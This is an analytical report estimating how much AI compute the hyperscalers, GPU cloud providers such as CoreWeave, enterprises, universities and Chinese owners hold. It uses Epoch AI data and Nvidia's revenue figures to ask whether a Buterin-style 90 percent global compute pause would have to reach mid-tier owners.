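# AI compute held by GPU clouds, enterprises, universities and research laboratories

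## The 90 percent proposal and the holders in question

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's own designs, that developers use to train and run AI models. Five American companies own most of it: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The rest belongs to many more owners, including firms that rent out chips by the hour, companies that run their own machines, universities and public laboratories. If the world wanted to switch off 90 percent of its AI compute for a year or two, would the shutdown have to include anyone besides the largest companies?

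A 90 percent cut leaves a tenth of the world's compute running, so the owners that escape the cut, whether by rule or because nobody found them, can hold no more than a tenth between them. The five big companies own about 71 percent on current estimates, so switching off all their chips would not be enough, and other owners would have to shut down chips too. It is much less clear whether those owners would include a university with a few hundred chips. That depends on who owns the rest of the compute and on how the cut works.

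### Buterin's proposal

The 90 percent figure comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In a 2023 essay, he argued for developing technologies that protect people and spread power, such as vaccines and computer security, faster than technologies that do harm. Critics in the AI safety community replied that this was fine if strong AI was half a century away, but that it might be three years away, in which case someone also had to slow the harmful technologies. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) called this the most compelling argument against his earlier essay and asked what regulation he would support if the critics were right.

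Buterin's first choice was legal liability, mainly for the people who use AI systems and the companies that develop or deploy them. He would turn to hardware only if he became convinced that the world needed something more forceful. The goal would then be the ability to cut the compute available worldwide by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. He wanted people to build this capability in advance but not use it until there were warning signs that near-superintelligent AI was starting to risk catastrophe. Until then, he thought, it would place little burden on developers.

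He mentioned registering chips and verifying their location as ways to do this, then sketched a more advanced one. Manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets the machine run only if it receives a new digital signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anybody can check. If any one body withheld its signature, the machine would stop, so each could trigger the pause alone, and a deadlock would leave the machine off.

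Buterin specified that the signatures would be device-independent, so the same three signatures would unlock every machine and there would be no practical way to authorise one without authorising the rest. He added that the hardware could demand a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, so that nobody could pass them around in private. He wanted device independence because governments that order a shutdown by law tend to exempt their own armed forces and the companies close to them, and he thought militaries were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. The scheme therefore cannot exempt universities either, and any hardware still running during the pause must be hardware that never carried the chip.

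Buterin excluded consumer devices because he thought nobody should put kill switches in laptops, and he set the target below 100 percent partly to avoid forcing harsh measures on small countries. But he gave no threshold for "industrial-scale" hardware. If the term refers to a type of chip, the scheme covers eight data-center GPUs in a university basement, because they are the same product that Microsoft buys. If it refers to the size of an installation, the scheme probably doesn't cover them. The signature mechanism fits the first reading better, since a manufacturer knows what kind of chip it is making but not how many will end up in one room.

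Buterin preferred limiting hardware to regulating particular models because model rules become outdated. California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill, set a threshold of $100 million in training cost, and soon afterwards the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. He argued that compute has mattered across several generations of AI, so cutting it by a factor of ten to a hundred could decide whether people stop a runaway system. He called both liability and the pause stopgaps, because a task that takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. Coinlive reported that when a critic called the idea naive without military enforcement, Buterin agreed that it was daunting but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult.

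Buterin returned to the subject in December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building AI data centers (Thubron, 2025, *Bernie Sanders calls for a pause on new AI data centers*). He answered that preparing the capability to cut 90 to 99 percent of computing power at a critical moment would be more effective than just slowing down immediately, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025). He also favoured treating very large clusters differently from consumer hardware. That distinction again leaves out the range between the two, which includes most of the smaller owners.

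By November 2026 he sounded more favorable to a simple slowdown. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) quotes him as writing that a slowdown in the scaling of compute "seems quite net good", since better algorithms would let today's data centers do in four years what bigger ones could do in two. The two positions are compatible because a moratorium stops new construction and leaves every installed chip running, while the pause capability targets the installed chips.

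### Who the holders are

The most detailed public estimates of chip ownership come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI names the largest owners and groups many of the smaller ones under "Other", a category for which it has no definitive breakdown. The classes below divide owners more finely.

| Class | Who belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
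| Hyperscaler | The five largest US owners of AI compute: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Google, which splits its chips among its own AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers |
| Frontier lab | Developers of the most capable general AI models | xAI, which owned most of the compute it used before SpaceX bought it |
| GPU cloud provider, or neocloud | Newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips | CoreWeave, the largest |
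| Enterprise with an on-premises fleet | Companies that buy AI chips for their own use, in their own building or in rented data-center space | Tesla, which trains driving software |
| University or public laboratory | Research institutions that own AI chips or supercomputers with GPUs | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, home of the El Capitan supercomputer |
| Chinese owner | Companies in mainland China, as one group where the data do not divide them | Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company |

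Mid-tier holders own data-center AI chips but are neither hyperscalers nor frontier labs. They are GPU cloud providers, enterprises, universities and public laboratories. Epoch AI thinks GPU clouds are most likely the most important group after the hyperscalers. It names CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and says there are at least dozens more.

Some owners could go in more than one row. Oracle counts as a hyperscaler, although Epoch AI notes that the term only sometimes includes it. There is a case for moving it to the mid-tier, because it mainly rents out its AI chips, as CoreWeave does. But Oracle is an old and very large software company with a general cloud business, and moving it would make the mid-tier look much bigger even though no chips had changed owners. xAI counts as a frontier lab, even though it now belongs to SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, because its chips are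 used to develop a frontier model. Tesla counts as an enterprise. Elon Musk runs both xAI and Tesla, but Tesla buys chips for its own products, and a regulator would deal with it as a separate owner.

Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" for purchases that governments outside the United States support or facilitate, which Epoch AI estimates at around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. These purchases have no separate row because companies rather than states appear to own most of the chips, so each project is counted under its owner, which is often a GPU cloud. "China" refers to where the buyer is based, not to state ownership, and Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately.

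### Counting in H100-equivalents

Owners hold many kinds of chip, and a simple count would treat an old one and a new one alike. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU that went on sale in 2022. The calculation takes the number of operations a chip can perform per second at its peak, in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work, and divides it by the same figure for the H100:

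H100e of a fleet = number of chips × (peak of one chip ÷ peak of one H100)

A mixed fleet's total is the sum of the results for each type of chip. Google's TPUv7, for instance, performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit figure.

H100e measures peak operations rather than useful work. A chip reaches its peak only when data arrive fast enough from memory and neighbouring chips, and when the software keeps all of its circuits busy. An idle chip still counts in full, as does a chip in a scattered group that could never train a large model together. The unit also suits some owners badly, such as public laboratories, which run physical simulations on many of their GPUs. These simulations often use 64-bit arithmetic, and a rating in 8-bit operations is a poor guide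 to how well a machine runs them. H100e is still the best common measure available for comparing how much AI work different owners could do, but a 90 percent cut in H100e would not necessarily mean 90 percent less AI work.

### Owner, user and host

A chip's owner, its user and the operator of the building that houses it are often three different companies. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, in its version of November 2026, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips at Stargate Abilene, a data-center campus in Texas, and OpenAI as their user. It puts the site at about 1,019,000 H100e, with 824 megawatts of power for the computing equipment and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, said in an interview in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out of the Stargate facility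 in Texas.

Crusoe, a data-center developer, put up the buildings. Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture for the first two, sponsored by funds of the asset manager Blue Owl and by the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. Bisnow reported that the same partners later raised $11.6 billion for the second phase. The campus stands on a site of another company, Lancium. According to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, Oracle took a 15-year lease and agreed to pay for the Nvidia chips, which it rents to OpenAI.

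The word "operate" is ambiguous here. Crusoe described itself in 2024 as the designer, builder and operator of the data center, while Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) describes Oracle as operating the facilities as part of its cloud. Both are probably right, with Crusoe running the building and Oracle the machines inside it, though neither source specifies this division. A campus can also have several tenants. Microsoft is taking two more buildings at Abilene, which will bring the total to ten, according to Newsday.

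Epoch AI assigns compute to the cloud company when a lab rents it, so the chips that OpenAI uses at Abilene count as Oracle's. Epoch AI calls its approach to ownership informal, and where outside investors hold part of the equipment through a joint venture, it may still attribute all of it to the technology company. This approach is reasonable for identifying who controls the chips, but poor for identifying who would be affected by a cut. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use, so a rule that shut down only what frontier labs own would barely affect either of them. A rule that spared GPU clouds would also spare some of the computing that Microsoft and Meta do on rented chips.

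An enforcer also has to decide whom to address. Oracle could switch off the servers at Abilene, and whoever runs the building could cut the power and cooling. OpenAI could stop its own jobs, but other customers could still use the machines.

### Stock and flow

Buterin's target concerns the stock of AI compute, meaning all the chips in existence at a given date, since "available compute" is whatever could run on the day the pause begins. His signature mechanism works through the flow, meaning the chips manufacturers sell in a given period, because they would build the trusted chip into new hardware. On the day they started, none of the existing stock would have it. The switch could reach 90 percent of the world's compute only once hardware without the trusted chip had fallen to a tenth of the total, either because old hardware was retired or because sales of new hardware grew. How soon that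 happens depends on how quickly the industry grows.

Other proposals address only the production of new chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Holliday, suggested that for perhaps ten years manufacturers stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing models. This halt would not by itself address the training-capable chips already in data centers.

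The distinction also matters for the estimates, because the evidence on ownership comes mostly from sales. Epoch AI starts largely from the revenue of chip makers, who record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips can then take weeks or months to reach their final owner and be installed in a working data center. The count excludes unsold inventory at Nvidia and others. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) found that two of the eight buildings at Abilene were running in March 2026 and six were unfinished. A total based on sales would have included any chips already delivered for those six, although switching them off would have had no effect because they were not yet running.

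## Estimating the total from chip sales

Few owners publish how many AI chips they have, but a handful of companies supply the chips, and most of them report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is the main public dataset built on those sales. It covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2022 onward. Most of the mid-tier's chips are in the remainder not assigned to a large identified buyer, so an error in the estimate for Microsoft or xAI also changes the figure for GPU clouds and universities.

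### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each supplier has sold. In the simplest case, it divides revenue by average price. For example, AMD, which also makes GPUs, designed the MI308X around US export rules and disclosed $390 million of 2025 sales of the chip to China. At an average price of $12,000, that is about 32,500 chips. For other chips, Epoch AI takes the prices, and sometimes the volumes, from earnings calls, analysts and the press. It then converts the counts to H100e and adds them up to get the world total.

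That total was roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million. Its count probably ended a quarter sooner, since Epoch AI now puts sales up to the third quarter of 2025 at about 16 million. The stock tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old. The estimate therefore depends far more on who bought chips in 2025 than on who bought them in 2022 or 2023.

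The total of 20 million includes chips that were still waiting to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The total excludes any GPUs from before 2022 that still run in universities. It also excludes the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Epoch AI says those two programs produce far fewer chips than Google's and Amazon's.

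### Assigning the chips to buyers

The chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers are the easiest to assign to an owner. Epoch AI counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium and Inferentia chips as Amazon's, because it knows of no completed sales to anyone else by the end of 2025. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it estimates that the TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. They make up most of Google's total of about 5 million H100e, which is roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute.

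Nvidia's chips are harder to trace to their users because they may pass through a server maker first. However, for most quarters of 2024 and 2025, Nvidia told investors that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI takes this phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and takes "hyperscalers" to mean the same four plus Meta.

Epoch AI divided that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3 percent, Amazon for 7.5 percent and Google for 5.6 percent. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of shares and divided by 0.88, because data centers brought in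 about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue at the time and the hyperscalers presumably buy few gaming cards.

No comparable analyst figures were available for most of 2025, so Epoch AI adjusted the 2024 shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share because a constant share would have meant that Meta spent a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips in a year when it was spending heavily on AI.

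| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | roughly 5% | 7–8% |

A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers pay less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less per server than GPU clouds do. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by this factor:

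(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If *h* is one half, a 5 percent discount gives 1.03 and a 10 percent discount gives 1.06. Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

Two outside figures provide a rough check on these shares. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. That would have been about 12.5 percent of the year's sales, close to the 11 percent in the table, although Meta never confirmed that it bought them. Oracle's share implies that it bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus had about half that amount installed by September. This seems reasonable for Oracle's biggest project, but it would also fit a somewhat higher or lower share.

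Epoch AI estimated xAI's holdings from its two data centers in Memphis, which had about 550,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025. For AMD, it relied mostly on Omdia, which attributed about half of the 2024 sales of AMD's main AI chip to Meta, about 30 percent to Microsoft and just over 10 percent to Oracle. Epoch AI extended these shares to 2025 with wide ranges, such as 30 to 60 percent for Meta. It assigned all sales of AMD's MI300A, a chip mainly for scientific computing, to "Other" because the buyers include the US national laboratories.

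Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges. It reports the median as its estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of its uncertainty interval.

### What remains for the mid-tier

The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. As of late November 2026, Epoch's series still ended at the fourth quarter of 2025.

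| End of 2025 | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| World total, all chips sold | about 20 million | 100% |
| Less the five hyperscalers | about 14.2 million | 71% |
| Less xAI | about 0.55 million | 3% |
| Less Chinese companies, official purchases | about 1 million | 5% |
| Remainder | about 4.2 million | 21% |
| Less chips smuggled into China | 0.3–1.6 million | 2–8% |
| **Mid-tier** | **about 2.6–3.9 million** | **13–20%** |

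The smuggled chips have to be subtracted because Nvidia sold them to buyers outside China, so they would otherwise count as mid-tier compute. Epoch AI thinks these buyers were mostly server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies. The range in the last row comes entirely from the estimate of smuggled chips.

The other important input is the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia compute, which Epoch AI puts at around 60 percent. Epoch AI also says that roughly a quarter of Nvidia compute belongs to owners other than the hyperscalers, xAI, CoreWeave and official Chinese buyers. Subtracting CoreWeave's estimated 852,000 H100e from the remainder in the table leaves about 3.4 million. If that is a quarter of Nvidia compute, Nvidia's chips total 13 or 14 million H100e. The rest of the 20 million is enough to cover Google's TPUs and a few million H100e from Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so the figures are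 at least consistent with one another. With an Nvidia total of that size, an error of five percentage points in the hyperscalers' share would change the mid-tier estimate by about 0.7 million H100e. Allowing for that error and for smuggling widens the range to about 2 to 4.5 million, or 10 to 23 percent of the world total.

The TPU estimate matters much less, even though its interval is wide. Google owned all the TPUs, so if there were fewer of them, the world total would shrink while the mid-tier's holdings stayed the same, and the mid-tier's share would rise by about a percentage point at most. The installation lag also has little effect on the share if it is about the same for every owner, although only 60 to 80 percent of the compute the mid-tier had bought would be running.

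A 90 percent cut could leave at most a tenth of the world total running, or about 2 million H100e. The whole mid-tier would fit within that amount only if its size were at the very bottom of the range.

### Why "Other" has no breakdown

Nvidia's regulatory filings report what share of its revenue comes from its biggest direct customers but do not name them, and many are server makers. About 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of its data-center sales to those customers were for end users in the United States and Europe. It bases such estimates on purchase orders, product specifications and other internal records, but publishes only broad categories.

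Analysts can estimate how much compute Microsoft or Meta owns because each buys enough chips to be worth tracking. Most GPU clouds are too small for that, and only a few of the owners in "Other" publish a figure that converts easily to H100e. Epoch AI thinks GPU clouds may own a majority of the Nvidia compute that remains after subtracting CoreWeave's, but it doesn't give a number. Nvidia's figure for sovereign AI doesn't help, because GPU clouds make many of those purchases. Some industry researchers probably know more, since Epoch AI says it relies on their public work and that its dataset is no substitute for the work they don't make public.

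### China as a single group

Epoch AI identifies most Chinese purchases by the type of chip. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules, so nearly all of them went to Chinese buyers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold all the Ascend chips it made and that they all stayed in China, because customers in most other countries can buy better American chips and the US government has warned that using Huawei's could bring penalties.

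This works well enough for a national total, but a chip's model number doesn't show which Chinese company bought it. Alibaba and a small GPU cloud could both own H20s. Analysts and Nvidia's customer disclosures provide this information for the American companies, but Epoch AI has left the Chinese breakdown for later work. Of the roughly 1 million H100e in the Chinese group, about 400,000 come from officially sold Nvidia chips, and most of the rest must come from Huawei chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei leads in rated operations but may not lead in real work.

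The mid-tier figure therefore leaves out small Chinese owners, who belong in it but can't be counted. They hold between almost nothing and 1 million H100e, which would add at most five percentage points to the mid-tier's share. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad already count under the cloud company that owns them.

### What Nvidia sold in 2026

The best evidence for 2026 is Nvidia's revenue. With its results for the quarter ending in April 2026, Nvidia began dividing data-center sales into two categories. Nvidia defines Hyperscale as revenue from "the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies". AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise (ACIE) covers purpose-built AI data centers "across industries and countries". Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, described a similar group on an earnings call, including regional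 AI clouds and companies with machines on their own premises.

ACIE is thus close to the mid-tier, but its definition does not mention frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic matter little here because they mostly rent, but xAI buys its own chips. In August 2026 Nvidia moved an unnamed company from ACIE to Hyperscale because the company's business model had changed, and revised the earlier quarters to match. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management concluded that the company was SpaceX, xAI's owner, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SPCX Now Accounts for 5% of Nvidia Revenue* (2026). This is plausible because SpaceX had started renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes. If Munster is right, ACIE included xAI until the summer of 2026 and no longer does.

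The revised figures below are in billions of dollars. Those for the last quarter come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, and the shares are calculated from the figures.

| Quarter ending | Data center | Hyperscale | ACIE | ACIE share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 22.6 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 52% |
| January 2025 | 35.6 | 19.9 | 15.6 | 44% |
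| April 2025 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 43% |
| July 2025 | 41.1 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 41% |
| October 2025 | 51.2 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 31% |
| January 2026 | 62.3 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 32% |
| April 2026 | 75.2 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 43% |
| July 2026 | 89.0 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 45% |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% |

ACIE sales almost tripled in the year to October 2026, and their share of data-center revenue rose from 31 to 44 percent. But October 2025 was the lowest point in the series, so starting there exaggerates the change. The share had been higher in early 2024, and it slipped slightly in the latest quarter. Nvidia's figures from before it moved the unnamed company put ACIE at 41 percent in October 2025, so comparing them with the new 44 percent would wrongly suggest almost no change.

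Some of the growth in ACIE came from government projects. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that sovereign AI revenue more than tripled. Nvidia has also supported GPU clouds directly, and Epoch AI believes it did so partly to avoid depending on a few powerful buyers. Tom's Hardware reported that by October 2026 Nvidia had $32 billion of agreements to sell GPU clouds hardware and take part of their rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum.

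### Checking the stock estimate against the new categories

Epoch AI wrote its method in April 2026, before Nvidia published this split, so the new figures offer a partial check on it. The original version, with the unnamed company still in ACIE, is better for this check because Epoch AI counts xAI separately from the hyperscalers. Hyperscale made up about 55 percent of data-center revenue in the year to January 2026, close to what Epoch AI assumed. The year before, it made up 47 percent, compared with about 53 percent in Epoch AI's estimates.

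Nvidia's own statements are also slightly inconsistent. In the quarter ending in April 2025, it attributed just under 50 percent of data-center revenue to large cloud providers, a group that Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta. The original split gives Hyperscale only 45 percent for the same quarter, even though that category should include Meta. Nvidia may once have counted some GPU clouds as large cloud providers. If so, Epoch AI may have assigned slightly too many chips to the hyperscalers in 2024 and too few to the mid-tier. The error would be small, because the world added only about 5 million H100e that year and a shift of six percentage points would be 0.3 million.

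The unnamed company may cause an error in the opposite direction. Subtracting one version of Nvidia's figures from the other shows that the company bought about $18 billion of hardware in the year to January 2026. Epoch AI puts the price of a Blackwell GPU, the generation after Hopper, at under $50,000 including its share of the rack and networking, and counts each one as about 2.5 H100e. If the company bought only Blackwells, $18 billion would have paid for at least 900,000 H100e, well above the 550,000 in the table for xAI. Some of the chips may not have been running yet, and Epoch AI warns that estimates based on operating data centers tend to be too low. If the company is SpaceX, the mid-tier total in the table could include 300,000 or more H100e that belong to xAI.

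The company that Nvidia moved may not be SpaceX, however. It accounted for about 6 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending in April 2026, while Munster estimated SpaceX's share at about 3 percent. Either his estimate was low or Nvidia moved a different company. In any case, the two possible corrections would roughly cancel out, so the mid-tier range can stay as it is.

### Why the hyperscalers' share rose through 2025

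The hyperscalers' share of the world's compute rose to 71 percent while they were also taking a growing part of Nvidia's sales. ACIE's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue fell from 48 percent in the year to January 2025 to 36 percent in the year to January 2026, or from 53 to 45 percent under the original classification. Nvidia's other customers are now growing faster, but the mid-tier's recovery began in 2026, after Epoch AI's series ends. This difference in timing explains most of the apparent conflict between the two trends.

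Hyperscalers hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute than of Nvidia compute because Google and Amazon have their own chips. Hyperscalers own about 60 percent of Nvidia compute but all of the TPUs and Trainium chips, which do not appear in Nvidia's revenue. A GPU cloud could buy the same fraction of Nvidia's output every year and still hold a shrinking share of the world total if Google built TPUs quickly enough.

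Revenue is also an imperfect measure of computing power. It includes networking equipment and some software, and the hyperscalers get more chips for each dollar. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have also become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a dollar a GPU cloud spent in late 2026 probably bought considerably more computing power than a dollar Microsoft spent in 2024. Purchases in 2026 will therefore change the ownership shares by more than the revenue figures indicate.

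### The likely direction in 2026

The mid-tier's share probably rose by a few percentage points in 2026. ACIE made up 44 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue over the three quarters to October 2026, up from 36 percent in the year to January 2026. The remainder in the subtraction table, 21 percent of world compute, consists mostly of chips from that earlier year. If the remainder's share of new compute grew in proportion to ACIE's share of revenue, it would be about 26 percent in 2026.

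Epoch AI expects the world's stock to grow by a factor of two to three during the year. If the remainder makes up 21 percent of the old stock and 26 percent of the new, its share would reach about 24 percent by the end of 2026. This figure includes smuggled chips and assumes Nvidia will keep supplying about two-thirds of new compute. That assumption seems fair, because Nvidia's data-center revenue over those three quarters was about twice what it had been a year earlier, and some analysts expected Google's TPU volumes to double as well, from roughly 2 million chips to more than 4 million, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's share of new compute would have to fall to about 54 percent before the remainder's share stopped rising.

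Some of the share that hyperscalers lose will go to frontier labs rather than the mid-tier. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs for itself, and Epoch AI estimates that the gigawatt planned for 2026 would be about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. Some ACIE revenue may also come from China, where Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products in the October quarter, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*. Nvidia does not specify the category for those sales, but if all of them were in ACIE, they would make up about 5 percent of its revenue.

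The growth in absolute terms is much larger than the change in share. If the world's stock reaches 40 to 60 million H100e by the end of 2026, a 24 percent remainder would be roughly 10 to 14 million, up from 4.2 million a year earlier.

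## What the GPU cloud providers own

GPU clouds probably own most of the mid-tier's compute. Nvidia's sales figures don't show how much each of them has, but the larger providers tell investors how many megawatts of data-center capacity they have running, because that capacity limits how much they can earn. Dividing a provider's megawatts by the estimated power each chip needs gives a rough count of its chips.

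### From megawatts to chips

The calculation has two steps:

number of chips = active power ÷ power per chip

H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip

The power per chip is considerably more than the GPU's rating. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, but the chip sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory and fans, and a cluster also needs network switches and storage. The electricity used by all this equipment is called IT power. Cooling the building takes more, so treating a whole building's consumption as IT power would overestimate the number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave quotes IT power, which is the usual practice among companies that sell computing capacity.

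CoreWeave is the best company for calibrating the method because it has published both its GPU count and its power capacity. In a March 2025 filing for its stock market listing, it disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024, or 1,440 watts per GPU. Epoch AI uses only the 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW that CoreWeave added during 2024, which gives 1,472 watts per GPU. Nearly all the new GPUs were H100s or H200s, which have the same power rating, while the older fleet was more mixed. A separate calculation from server specifications gives 1,454 watts.

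The amount of compute a megawatt supports depends heavily on the type of chip. CoreWeave ended 2022 with 17,000 GPUs on 10 MW, an average of only 588 watts each, because many of them were smaller graphics cards or older data-center chips. Epoch AI leaves those cards out of its estimate, partly because CoreWeave has probably retired many of them. Newer chips draw more power than an H100 but do much more computation with it. The table uses Epoch AI's power figures and its factor of about 2.5 H100e for each Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. The last column is calculated by division.

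| Nvidia GPU | Rating of the chip | IT power per GPU | H100e per GPU | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 700 W | 1,472 W | 1 | about 680 |
| B200 | 1,200 W | 2,080 W | about 2.5 | about 1,200 |
| B300 | 1,400 W | 2,258 W | about 2.5 | about 1,100 |

A megawatt of Blackwells has at least 1.6 times the computing capacity of a megawatt of H100s. Two providers with the same active power can differ by that much in capacity if one bought its chips two years earlier.

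### CoreWeave at the end of 2025

During 2025 CoreWeave reported how much power it had every quarter, but not how many GPUs. It had 420 MW at the end of March, 470 MW in June, 590 MW in September and 850 MW in December. Epoch AI therefore had to estimate which chips filled the new capacity. It assumed that CoreWeave bought roughly the same mix as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed the chips after a delay. It set the delay at one quarter for the first half of the year and shortened it to about five weeks by the end, because a longer delay would imply that a company adding 260 MW in three months had billions of dollars of GPUs in storage. CoreWeave's managers also said they had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to the buildings.

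On these assumptions, CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 758,000 to 805,000. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about 852,000 H100e, including chips bought for capacity that would open in the first weeks of 2026. Epoch AI describes the extra stock as 79,000 GPUs, but it also estimates that CoreWeave owned about 520,000 GPUs and was already running 497,000 of them, a difference of only about 23,000. The unit may be wrong, since 79,000 H100e would roughly match the difference of 71,000 H100e between the chips owned and those in operation.

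The interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as everyone else. CoreWeave was renting out Blackwells as early as February 2025 and may have received more of them than the average customer. However, the error can't be very large. If every chip that CoreWeave installed in 2025 had been a B200, the year's 490 MW would have held about 590,000 H100e, compared with about 530,000 in the estimate.

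Epoch AI also checked the fleet against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumed that an H100 or H200 rents for $2 an hour and a Blackwell for $3, and that customers pay for 80 percent of the available hours. This gave revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave took in. The match is reassuring, but the prices and the 80 percent are round numbers, and changing either by a tenth would move the result by about half a billion dollars.

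Another check compares CoreWeave with Stargate Abilene, which Epoch AI put at about 510,000 H100e on 590 MW of IT power as of March 2026, or 864 H100e per MW. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would support 734,000 H100e, about 6 percent below the main estimate.

CoreWeave owned a little over 4 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a 90 percent cut in that compute spared CoreWeave but no other GPU cloud, CoreWeave's chips would make up more than two-fifths of what could keep running.

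### CoreWeave in September 2026

CoreWeave had more than 1.7 GW of active power on 30 September 2026, twice as much as at the start of the year, according to its *Disciplined Growth at Scale Drives Record Third Quarter Revenue and Expanding Margins* (2026). At 864 H100e per MW, 1.7 GW is about 1.5 million H100e.

The true figure is probably higher. The ratio of 864 H100e per MW describes Abilene in March 2026, and Epoch AI's later entry for the same campus lists about 1,019,000 H100e on 824 MW, which is more than 1,200 per MW. That ratio would be too high for CoreWeave, which still had about a quarter of a million H100s and H200s at the end of 2025. It seems fairer to keep the estimate of 781,000 H100e for the first 850 MW and assume that the second 850 MW holds about 1,090 H100e per MW, as the capacity added in 2025 did. The total is then roughly 1.7 million H100e.

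CoreWeave's revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 implies a similar number. On Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and use, the older chips would have earned about $0.9 billion, and the other $2.8 billion would have required about 525,000 Blackwells. Together, the two groups average nearly 1.6 million H100e over the quarter, during which active power grew from about 1.5 to 1.7 GW. A range of 1.5 to 1.7 million H100e seems reasonable for the end of September.

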